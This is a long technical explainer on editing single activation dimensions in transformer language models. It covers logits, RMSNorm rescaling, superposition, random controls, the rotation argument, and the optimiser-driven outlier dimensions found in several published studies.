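# Editing a single activation dimension in a small language model: what it shows, and how far the finding carries

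## What it means to edit one dimension of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In computing the probabilities, the network produces many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can stop the computation partway, change one activation, let the computation continue and compare the output with that of an unedited run. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the edit must have caused any difference in output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on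 experiments of this kind.

The smallest such experiment changes a single number in the model's main internal vector. It takes little compute and often has a visible effect. The effect is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what that number is, how it reaches the output, and what other edits the experimenter tried for comparison.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "Rome is in", a transformer first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which gives a vector of d numbers for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, so the vector at "in" can receive information from the vector at "Rome". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Each block computes a vector of d numbers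 and adds it to the vector already at that position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 entries per vector, yields 1,459,200 residual numbers, counting only one snapshot per layer. A single-dimension edit could change any one of them.

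After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position (explained below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

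The hidden layer of the MLP block contains a second set of numbers, called neurons, and typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the incoming residual vector and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The block multiplies the result by the neuron's fixed output vector and adds the product to the residual stream, so a neuron with the value 3 adds three times its output vector.

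### Dimensions, neurons and directions

A dimension here means one numbered entry of the residual stream, such as entry 731 of 2,048. A neuron is one entry of an MLP's hidden layer. Informal write-ups often call both neurons, but editing them has different effects. Raising a dimension by 1 changes only that entry, while raising a neuron by 1 shifts nearly all the residual dimensions, in proportions that training has fixed.

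A direction is any line through the d-dimensional space, and it usually combines many dimensions. The dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and summing the products. A single dimension is a direction with a 1 in one entry and zeros everywhere else. A neuron's output vector also defines a direction, as does the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman", which researchers have used as a gender direction.

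The numbered axes are special for neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for its axes. It lists the transformer's residual stream among the spaces without a privileged basis, because in principle one can rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. A finding about neurons therefore does not automatically apply to dimensions of the residual stream. Even in a privileged basis, the units may not mean anything simple. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who began with single neurons found them polysemantic, or responsive to several unrelated kinds of input.

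### Making the edit

Write h for the current value of the chosen dimension at a chosen layer and token position. There are four basic edits:

- Set: replace h by a fixed number c.
- Add: replace h by h + a.
- Scale: replace h by s × h, where s = 0 removes the value and s = −1 reverses it.
- Patch: replace h by the value that the same dimension takes, at the same layer, in a run on another prompt.

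Setting, adding and scaling can give quite different results. Setting removes the differences between prompts in that dimension, while adding keeps them and shifts every value by the same amount. Scaling changes large entries a great deal and leaves entries that are zero unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues compared adding and scaling for whole activation vectors rather than single entries. They prefer scaling because it only strengthens, weakens or reverses what the model has already computed.

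Patching needs a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures the change in the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but not the language or the type of statement, while the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language.

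Ablating an activation means removing its information, usually by replacing its value in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation uses the average over many prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special status. If a dimension is normally around 30, setting it to 0 no more removes its information than setting it to 60. Resample ablation uses the value from a different prompt, so the replacement is a number the model actually produces, but the results are noisy. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole blocks of a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect*, they resampled from 15 alternative prompts, and the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

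The experimenter must also choose where to make the edit. An edit at one position in one layer leaves the other positions intact, and later attention blocks can bring the original information back from there. Later layers can also add to the edited dimension again, so a value set to zero at layer 10 need not be zero at layer 15. Editing every position in every layer prevents both but disturbs the model much more. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which examines how a model's own answer influences its next one, uses both narrow and broad edits. Its patches add a vector at a single answer token in a single layer, to find the depth from which the information has moved to other positions. Its ablations remove a direction at every position throughout a band of layers, replacing its value with the mean over 100 passages of Wikipedia text. Because an ablation on that scale can damage the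 model in general, the study also measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, how it scores on a standard knowledge test, and how it answers each question on its own.

Finally, an edit has a size, or dose. Adding 5 can be a large or small change depending on how large the other entries are, so the edit's size is more informative when given relative to the length of the residual vector.

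### Measuring what changed

The most common outcome measure is the logit margin, or logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen rival, such as "Italy" minus "France". It cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a mechanism that raises the logits of all country names by the same amount. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit always raises the margin by 2, but, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Checking only whether the top answer flips is cruder than either measure, since it misses the many edits that push a model most of the way to a flip.

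The margin can rise either because the right answer gained or because the rival lost, and this ambiguity matters a good deal for large edits. If the model starts out confident in a wrong answer, any damage that flattens the probabilities will shrink that answer's lead over the right one, which improves the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the individual logits.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares all the probabilities before and after the edit. If P is the edited distribution and Q the original, it is the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An edit that raises "Italy" and "France" by 3 logits each leaves the margin between them unchanged but produces a nonzero KL divergence. Stoehr and colleagues used both measures because they wanted interventions that flip the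 answer between two tokens and leave the rest of the distribution in place. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an edit improved the model's predictions or damaged them.

Experimenters can also have the edited model generate text and read the result. This is the closest to what a user would notice, but the hardest to interpret. Each generated token becomes part of the next input, so a single different word early on can change the rest of the text. The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep applying the edit at each new token or stop after the prompt.

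### One edit, two effects on the logits

The last step of the computation is simple enough to write out in full. Most current models normalise with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the families that use it. RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned factor, the gain. If x is the final residual vector, g the gain and W the unembedding matrix, the logit of token v is

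$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{W_{v,j}\, g_j\, x_j}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

Editing dimension k affects this formula in two places. It changes the k-th term of the sum, raising the scores of tokens with a positive weight on that dimension and lowering the scores of those with a negative one. It also changes RMS(x), which divides every term, so the unedited dimensions count for slightly more or less.

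Suppose a vector has d = 2,048 entries, each either +1 or −1, so its RMS is 1. Adding 5 to a +1 entry makes it 6 and raises the sum of squares from 2,048 to 2,047 + 36 = 2,083. The new RMS is √(2,083/2,048), or 1.0085, so every other entry shrinks by about 0.8% after normalisation. Adding 45 instead makes the entry 46 and raises the sum of squares to 4,163 and the RMS to 1.43, so every other entry shrinks by about 30%.

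| Added to one entry | RMS of the vector | Edited entry after normalisation | Every other entry after normalisation (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 5.9 | 0.99 |
| 45 | 1.43 | 32.3 | 0.70 |
| 450 | 10.02 | 45.0 | 0.10 |

The last row extends the example to an unrealistically large edit. However much one adds, the edited entry cannot exceed √2,048, about 45.3, after normalisation. Beyond a certain point, a larger edit barely increases that entry's term and mainly shrinks the rest of the vector toward zero.

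A vector of 2,048 entries of size 1 has length √2,048, or about 45. Adding 45 to one entry therefore makes a change about as large as the whole vector, and adding 5 makes a change about 11% as large. Zhang and Sennrich show that RMSNorm gives the same result when the entire input is multiplied by a constant. Adding 50 in a model whose entries are ten times as large thus has the same effect as adding 5 here, so raw doses from two models, or from two layers of one model, are not comparable.

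Rescaling alone shrinks every margin between tokens but never changes their order. If the other dimensions together put "Italy" ahead of "France" by 4, a 30% shrinkage reduces the margin to 2.8. If they put the wrong answer ahead by 4, the same shrinkage moves the margin from −4 to −2.8. This looks like an improvement of 1.2, but the edited dimension's content contributed nothing to it. An experimenter who measures only the margin could wrongly conclude that the dimension promotes correct answers.

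The formula is exact for an edit after the last layer at the final position. An earlier edit also passes through the blocks in between, each of which normalises its own input, so the rescaling happens again at every block. The later blocks then add outputs of roughly ordinary size to a vector that still contains one huge entry, and the final normalisation shrinks their contributions too. McGrath and colleagues separate a component's direct effect, which travels straight to the logits, from its total effect, which also includes how the later blocks respond. To calculate a direct effect, they hold the RMS at its value in the unedited run so that contributions add up. This causes little error for a small edit, but it would leave out the 30% for an edit of 45.

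Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries before it divides. In the example, adding 5 to one entry raises the mean by only 5/2,048, or 0.0024, so this difference hardly matters. The assumption that all entries have the same size is less accurate, because real residual vectors often contain outlier dimensions, which take extreme values on most inputs. Some also contain massive activations, which are extremely large values in a fixed dimension that appear only at particular tokens, often the first. If one entry supplies much of the RMS, setting it to zero has the opposite effect and makes every other entry grow.

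### Superposition, with the same numbers

Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a property that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "the subject is a city", and many of them picture features as directions in activation space. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more at almost right angles, a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated superposition in tiny networks. With five features and only two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five occurred often. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions stored this way overlap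 slightly, which causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint activity in others.

A feature direction of length 1 has entries whose squares sum to 1. If the squares are spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, each entry is about 1/√2,048 = 0.022 in size. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) state the same expectation in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* for a coordinate system without special axes. With entries of this size, adding 5 to one dimension changes the dot product with each of thousands of features by 5 × 0.022, or about 0.11, upwards for features whose entry in that dimension is positive and downwards for the others.

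In the example vector, the dot product with a randomly chosen direction is typically about 1 in size. The 0.11 shift from an edit of 5 is therefore about a tenth of the ordinary background, and a network that already handles interference may well tolerate it. An edit of 45 shifts each feature's reading by about 1, as much as the background itself, before the 30% reduction from rescaling.

Adding 5 along the direction of one feature moves that feature by the full 5. The other features move by about 0.11 each, because two unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions overlap by about 0.022. Adding 5 to a single dimension has the same side effects, but it moves no feature by a large amount unless one lies largely along that axis. Only experiments can show whether any feature does.

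Trained language models also show a related kind of interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* analyses how a one-layer transformer with 256 residual dimensions completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to "utions", which never follows it in the training text. The model predicts the correct "E" only because all three routes to the output (direct, through attention, through the MLP) score it fairly high, although each route alone scores a wrong token higher. These overlaps are between weights, not activations, but they create the same problem for editing the residual stream, because part of what an edit changes may have no role in the behaviour under study. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of edits that steer a model towards a language, notes that any linear edit can affect several functions at once, even when it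 looks sparse in the chosen coordinates. The study therefore claims an effect under its own editing procedure, not the isolation of a single factor.

### Matched random controls

If almost any sufficiently large edit moves thousands of features, an effect on the output does not by itself show anything specific to dimension 731. A matched random control addresses this by making an edit of the same size to randomly chosen units or directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this in a space of 2,048 dimensions. For each edit along a direction that separates two languages, it draws random directions, scales them to the length of the real edit and adds them in its place. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the language direction, so its effect on the output comes from the disturbance alone.

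An edit to a single dimension has two natural controls, both using edits of the same size. Editing other, randomly chosen dimensions tests whether this dimension differs from the others. Editing along random directions tests whether individual dimensions differ at all from arbitrary combinations of dimensions.

A control edit has to change the activation vector by the same amount as the edit being tested. This is easy to get wrong with ablations, because edits of very different sizes are all called zero ablation. Setting a dimension from 45 to zero changes the vector by 45, but setting a randomly chosen dimension from 1 to zero changes it by only 1, so the second edit is worthless as a control for the first.

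The number of dimensions tried also matters. If someone tests all 2,048 and reports the most effective, its effect may look large only because it was selected. Even if the effects were bell-shaped noise, the largest would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Ten random controls will not reveal this problem, but testing the chosen dimension on new prompts that were not used to select it will.

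### Four claims that one edit may seem to support

Suppose that adding 5 to dimension 731 at layer 12 changes the model's completion of "Rome is in" from "Italy" to "France". The experimenter might conclude that the output depends on this dimension for this prompt, that the dimension carries a particular content (perhaps the country a city is in), that it does so on other prompts, or that it does so in other models. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that much of the field's trouble comes from moving from one such claim to a stronger one without the evidence for it. They sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association (does A go along with B?) through intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (for this input, would changing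 A have changed B?). Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If an edit makes the model refuse, the result shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism.

**The output depends on this dimension here.** A single pair of runs gives causal evidence only that the output responds to this edit at this size. If 731 normally ranges between −1 and 1, the addition shows how the model reacts to a value that never occurs in ordinary use, and the dimension may play no part when left alone. Testing whether its actual value mattered requires removing that value, by mean or resample ablation, or replacing it with the value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two such tests. If a value from a different prompt breaks the right answer, the original value was necessary to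 maintain it. If putting the original value into a run that would otherwise go wrong brings the right answer back, that value was sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, because restoring one component has no effect when two must both be intact, and removing one has no effect when either is enough. A null result from one test is therefore weak evidence that the dimension is idle. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) adds a third requirement, specificity, which an edit meets only if matched random edits fail to produce the same effect. Without specificity, the output may be responding to the size of the disturbance rather than to this dimension in particular.

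Changing the answer by editing a dimension does not show what that dimension represents. An edit could turn "Italy" into "France" because it altered the city, because it favoured one word over the other whatever the question, or because it weakened whatever had kept "France" in second place. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes the corresponding point about whole vectors, that replacing the entire residual state at a token locates important information but does not identify which feature within it is responsible. A single dimension is a narrower location, but under superposition it too takes part in many features. Showing what it represents would require a pattern across several patches. If dimension 731 carries the country, a value from "Paris is in" should push the answer towards "France" and one from "Madrid is in" towards "Spain", while a value from an Italian version of the Rome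 prompt should change little. Unrelated outputs should also change little, which the KL divergence is used to check. There must also be no other location that explains the behaviour equally well. Stoehr and colleagues note that an effective intervention may be necessary evidence that a behaviour is located in a given place but is not sufficient, since edits elsewhere may work just as well.

The claim that an edit has the same effect on other prompts needs separate evidence, because Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching result applies only to the prompts in the experiment. The residual vector at the last token differs between "Rome is in" and "The country where you find Rome is", so the same addition is applied to different values with a different RMS. The edit should be tested on prompts that played no part in choosing the dimension or the size of the edit. These should start with rephrasings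 of the question, then move to questions about other cities, and then to questions that have the same kind of answer but reach it by a different route. The evidence should include the result for each prompt as well as the average, because an edit that helps on half of the prompts and harms on the other half can average out to nothing, and a single prompt with a large effect can account for most of the average. Stoehr and colleagues had trouble generalising to new prompts with edits far larger than one dimension. On the training prompts, the vectors they trained to add throughout GPT-2 were generally more effective than scaling, but they lost much of that effect on the test prompts, probably because their many free parameters had fitted the training examples.

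**It does so in other models.** This claim can mean that a second model also has some dimension with this role, or that the same search procedure finds one there. It can't meaningfully refer to the same numbered dimension, because the numbering follows from each model's own training, and entry 731 of one model has no relation to entry 731 of another. Two models may not even have the same number of dimensions. Testing the claim requires repeating the whole search in the second model, with doses relative to that model's vector lengths, its own random controls and its own unseen prompts. The best candidate must beat the controls there as well, because a search that always returns its best candidate will return one in any model.

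## Whether a single dimension has a meaning of its own

Dimension 731 is easy to edit because software stores the residual vector as a numbered list. But the arithmetic of the transformer gives good reason to doubt that this dimension plays a distinct part in the computation.

### The rotation argument

To rotate a vector, one multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix Q, a matrix whose transpose undoes it (QQᵀ = I). The vector's length stays the same and so do the angles between vectors, but the individual entries change. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the entire residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm and get exactly the same outputs. With the residual vector written as a row x, the proof follows the computation from start to finish:

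1. Multiply the embedding table by Q. The stream now starts as xQ instead of x.
2. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length. The rotated vector has the same length, so the result is the old normalised vector times Q.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the left. The Q and the Qᵀ cancel, and each block receives the numbers it received before.
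4. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (and its bias, if it has one) by Q on the right. A block that used to add z now adds zQ, and the sum is (x + z)Q.
5. Multiply the unembedding matrix by Qᵀ. The rotation cancels once more, and every logit is unchanged.

All layers have to share one Q, as *ARO* (2026) points out, because they all add to the same vector. Step 3 also shows why neurons are different: rotating the model leaves every neuron's value unchanged on every input but changes the value of nearly every residual dimension.

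A two-dimensional example shows how this affects an edit. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and the readout for some token is (1, 0), so the logit is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. In these coordinates the logit depends only on the first coordinate, and setting that coordinate to zero lowers the logit to 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives a state of (−0.71, 4.95) and a readout of (0.71, 0.71). The logit is −0.5 + 3.5, which is still 3, but setting the first coordinate to zero now raises it to 3.5. The results differ because the first coordinate of the rotated model is a different direction. In the original coordinates it is (0.71, −0.71), a mixture of both old entries.

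The proof has two conditions. First, RMSNorm's gains must be multiplied into the next weight matrix beforehand, because they usually differ from entry to entry and unequal gains do not commute with a rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, does this in practice. Second, LayerNorm's mean subtraction must be moved into the weights, because it singles out the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ashkboos and colleagues do this by subtracting the mean from the embeddings and from what each block adds to the residual stream. Even without this step, the subtraction gives no one dimension a special role, because the all-ones direction weights all dimensions equally.

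The argument holds for real models. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to compress models as large as Llama-2 70B, rotating the stream so that its least important directions line up with axes they can delete. Elhage and colleagues multiplied a random rotation into the matrices of a trained model with 200 million parameters. The test loss barely changed from its baseline of 3.02 nats, and the change was much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

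This proves that the architecture permits any set of axes, but not that training picks one at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cautiously states the usual view that there is little reason to expect the stream's features to align with its axes. Training could still cause them to align.

### Trained models have unusual axes anyway

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, at Anthropic, studied this question after Tim Dettmers reported that certain residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Such large values conflict with how the three researchers expected a residual stream without special axes to behave, which was to spread features evenly across its coordinates.

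In their 200-million-parameter model, which has 1,280 residual dimensions, they counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them. Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

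Here μ is the mean of the d entries. Features in random directions would make the entries of a vector look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. One extreme entry can raise the kurtosis far above that. In the earlier example vector of 2,048 entries of size 1, raising one entry to 46 increases the kurtosis from 1 to about 530. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 throughout the model. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depend on using the standard axes. They point out that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out.

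To find the cause, they first tested LayerNorm, the only step in the forward computation that treats coordinates individually. They trained a model without LayerNorm's mean subtraction and with a single gain shared by all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

The next candidate explanation was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when adding large numbers to small ones, so keeping large quantities in their own coordinates might help a model. The rotated model was already evidence against this explanation for the forward pass. To test it for training, the researchers inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so its layers shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. Another used a different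 rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the baseline, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, though, the heavy tails reappeared in the axes the layers computed in. With independent rotations, only small traces remained. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates and reinforce one another.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimiser, or rule, that updates the weights during training, because they had ruled out the other causes they considered. They said they had not proved it.

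### How far Adam is to blame

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients, so its path depends on the choice of axes. If two weights have gradients (3, 4), gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 4 whatever axes one uses. On Adam's first step, each gradient is divided by its own size, so both weights move equally, along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (−0.71, 4.95) and Adam steps along (−1, 1), which is (0, 1.41) in the old axes. The two runs therefore diverge at the first step, even though they have the same loss and starting point. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows this inside attention heads, where rotating the query and key weights together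 leaves the function unchanged. Rotated copies of a transformer stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran the test that Elhage and colleagues had left undone. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, they trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, which adds a running average of earlier steps. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison is practical only for very small models. The result is strong evidence for this model. Caples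 and Neuhaus call it conclusive, but they tested only one architecture on one dataset, and a kurtosis near that of a bell curve doesn't prove that no axis is special.

A larger set of comparisons gives a less clear answer. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers, including their own, OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into a fixed random basis, computes Adam's step there and rotates the step back. Most runs used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing, whereas the ordinary softmax forces the head's attention weights to add up to 1. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

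| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
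| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per dimension | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one shared gain | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The first five rows support the claim that Adam causes the extremes. The last three show that rotating Adam's calculation is not enough to remove them, because separate gains for each dimension bring them back. Elhage and colleagues had found that removing those gains while keeping Adam made no difference. The two results are compatible if either Adam or the gains can produce the extremes alone, since removing only one would then change nothing.

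The last row probably reflects something else, because Kaul and colleagues report the first token separately for their longer training runs. Ordinary training at this size gave an average kurtosis of 515 at the first token and 142 elsewhere. OrthoAdam alone reduced these to 446 and 20, and adding the modified softmax reduced them to 10 and 7. So the extreme values at the first token depend largely on how attention works, while those at other positions depend largely on the optimiser.

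*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that the optimiser and the architecture act together. It defines kurtosis differently, with a minimum of 1, so its figures are not comparable with those above. Outliers emerged with every type of normalisation tested, including one with no learned gains. In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns during training, cut the kurtosis from 61 to 5 and improved perplexity. Removing the normalisation layers instead, with other changes to keep training stable, cut it to 12, and combining this with SOAP cut it to 1.2.

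The effect also appears in larger models. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, with an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Park and colleagues changed the optimiser (to Muon, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes), the gains and the embedding layer all at once. Their result therefore shows that a capable model can do without outliers, but not how much each change contributed.

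*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space, whereas the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues trained normally. These results may not conflict, because rotating the parameters can mix weights in ways that rotating the residual coordinates does not. Adam may benefit from some of the structure in a weight matrix without needing the residual stream's axes in particular.

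Most of the models that people download and edit were trained with Adam or a close relative, so they are likely to have unusual axes. Later fine-tuning with another optimiser may not remove them. In the comments on Caples and Neuhaus's post, one commenter guesses that switching from Adam to SGD would leave the privileged basis in place, because nothing in SGD pushes against it. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuning with Muon and with Adam, and found that activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other.

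### Special is not the same as meaningful

In the Anthropic model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a layer are outliers, or between 2% and 5%. The kurtosis result is only about these outliers, so it gives no reason to think that the other dimensions are easier to interpret than directions picked at random.

A large value doesn't make a dimension meaningful either. Kaul and colleagues find the outliers in the same dimensions whatever the input, and suspect that they are by-products of the optimiser that correspond to no feature of the text. If a value is about 40 on every prompt, its size can't distinguish Rome from Paris, although small variations around 40 might. *S2D* (2026) also describes the extreme magnitudes as mostly artefacts of optimisation, but treats the directions involved as meaningful. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence, without giving figures, that outlier dimensions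 do align with features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break each activation down into a few active parts. In *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, Guda treats statistical distinctness as only the minimum for calling part of the stream privileged, and also looks for a link to the model's behaviour.

A model can be trained to work without outliers, but one that developed them during training may still rely on them heavily, and switching them off can severely damage it.

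Dimension numbers do not carry over between models. The rotation argument has a simpler version, in which swapping entries 12 and 731 in the embeddings, the gains and every matrix leaves the outputs unchanged. Singh notes that Adam, though sensitive to rotation, is unaffected by reordering coordinates or flipping their signs. The training rule therefore does not tie a role to a number, and chance decides which dimension ends up unusual. The post *Finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers* describes odd behaviour in dimension 275 of one such model and traces it to a small variation in the random starting weights, which would have been different in another run. Even the number of dimensions is partly arbitrary, since *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to reproduce the same function in a wider residual stream. Two separately trained models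 may still contain similar features or neurons, but under unrelated numbers.

### The same edit along rotated axes

The rotation argument suggests a control that anyone can run. Generate a random orthogonal matrix of size d × d and take its columns as a new set of axes. There is no need to rotate the model itself, because editing coordinate k of a rotated model is the same as editing the original along the k-th column, q. If x is the residual vector and x·q its dot product with q, the basic edits become:

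- Add: replace x by x + a q.
- Set: replace x by x + (c − x·q) q.
- Scale: replace x by x + (s − 1)(x·q) q.

When q is a standard axis, these are the ordinary single-dimension edits. If someone has searched all 2,048 dimensions for the most effective one, a full set of 2,048 randomly rotated perpendicular axes is a better comparison than a handful of random directions. Repeating the search over the rotated axes, with the same prompts and doses, shows how strong an effect the best of 2,048 arbitrary axes can have. If that axis flips the answer as readily as dimension 731 does, the effect is no evidence that dimension 731 is a special unit. Several random rotations are better than one because the best axis's effect varies between rotations.

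Edits along standard and random axes still have to be the same size for a fair comparison. The squares of the coordinates add up to the same total in every rotated basis, so zeroing the axes one at a time removes the same squared amount on average. But a few outliers may account for most of that total in the standard basis, so zeroing one of them should be compared with a move of equal length along a random axis. Guda's experiments show how a mismatch can matter. Scrambling the directions with the most variation changed the generated text after 1.2 tokens on average, while scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace changed it after 22.9. But the control was also a much smaller disturbance, because 12 random dimensions out of several thousand hold very little of the vector.

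Even additions of equal size can differ in their effect on normalisation. Adding an amount a along an axis where the vector already has the value v raises the sum of squares by 2av + a². In the example vector, adding 5 to the entry of 46 raises the RMS by nearly 6%, whereas adding 5 along a typical random axis raises it by about 0.3%. An outlier dimension can have a larger effect than every rotated axis, for additions of the same size, partly because it rescales all the other entries more. Repeating the comparison with the RMS held at its unedited value separates this rescaling from the dimension's own contribution.

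## Switching off outlier dimensions, from BERT to eight newer models

If a model depends heavily on any one dimension, that dimension is most likely an outlier. Researchers have been switching off outlier dimensions since 2021. The early experiments edited one dimension at a time, mostly in BERT-type models. The most detailed recent study covers newer models and 50,000 passages of text, but it removes 4 to 38 dimensions at once.

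### One dimension at a time in BERT

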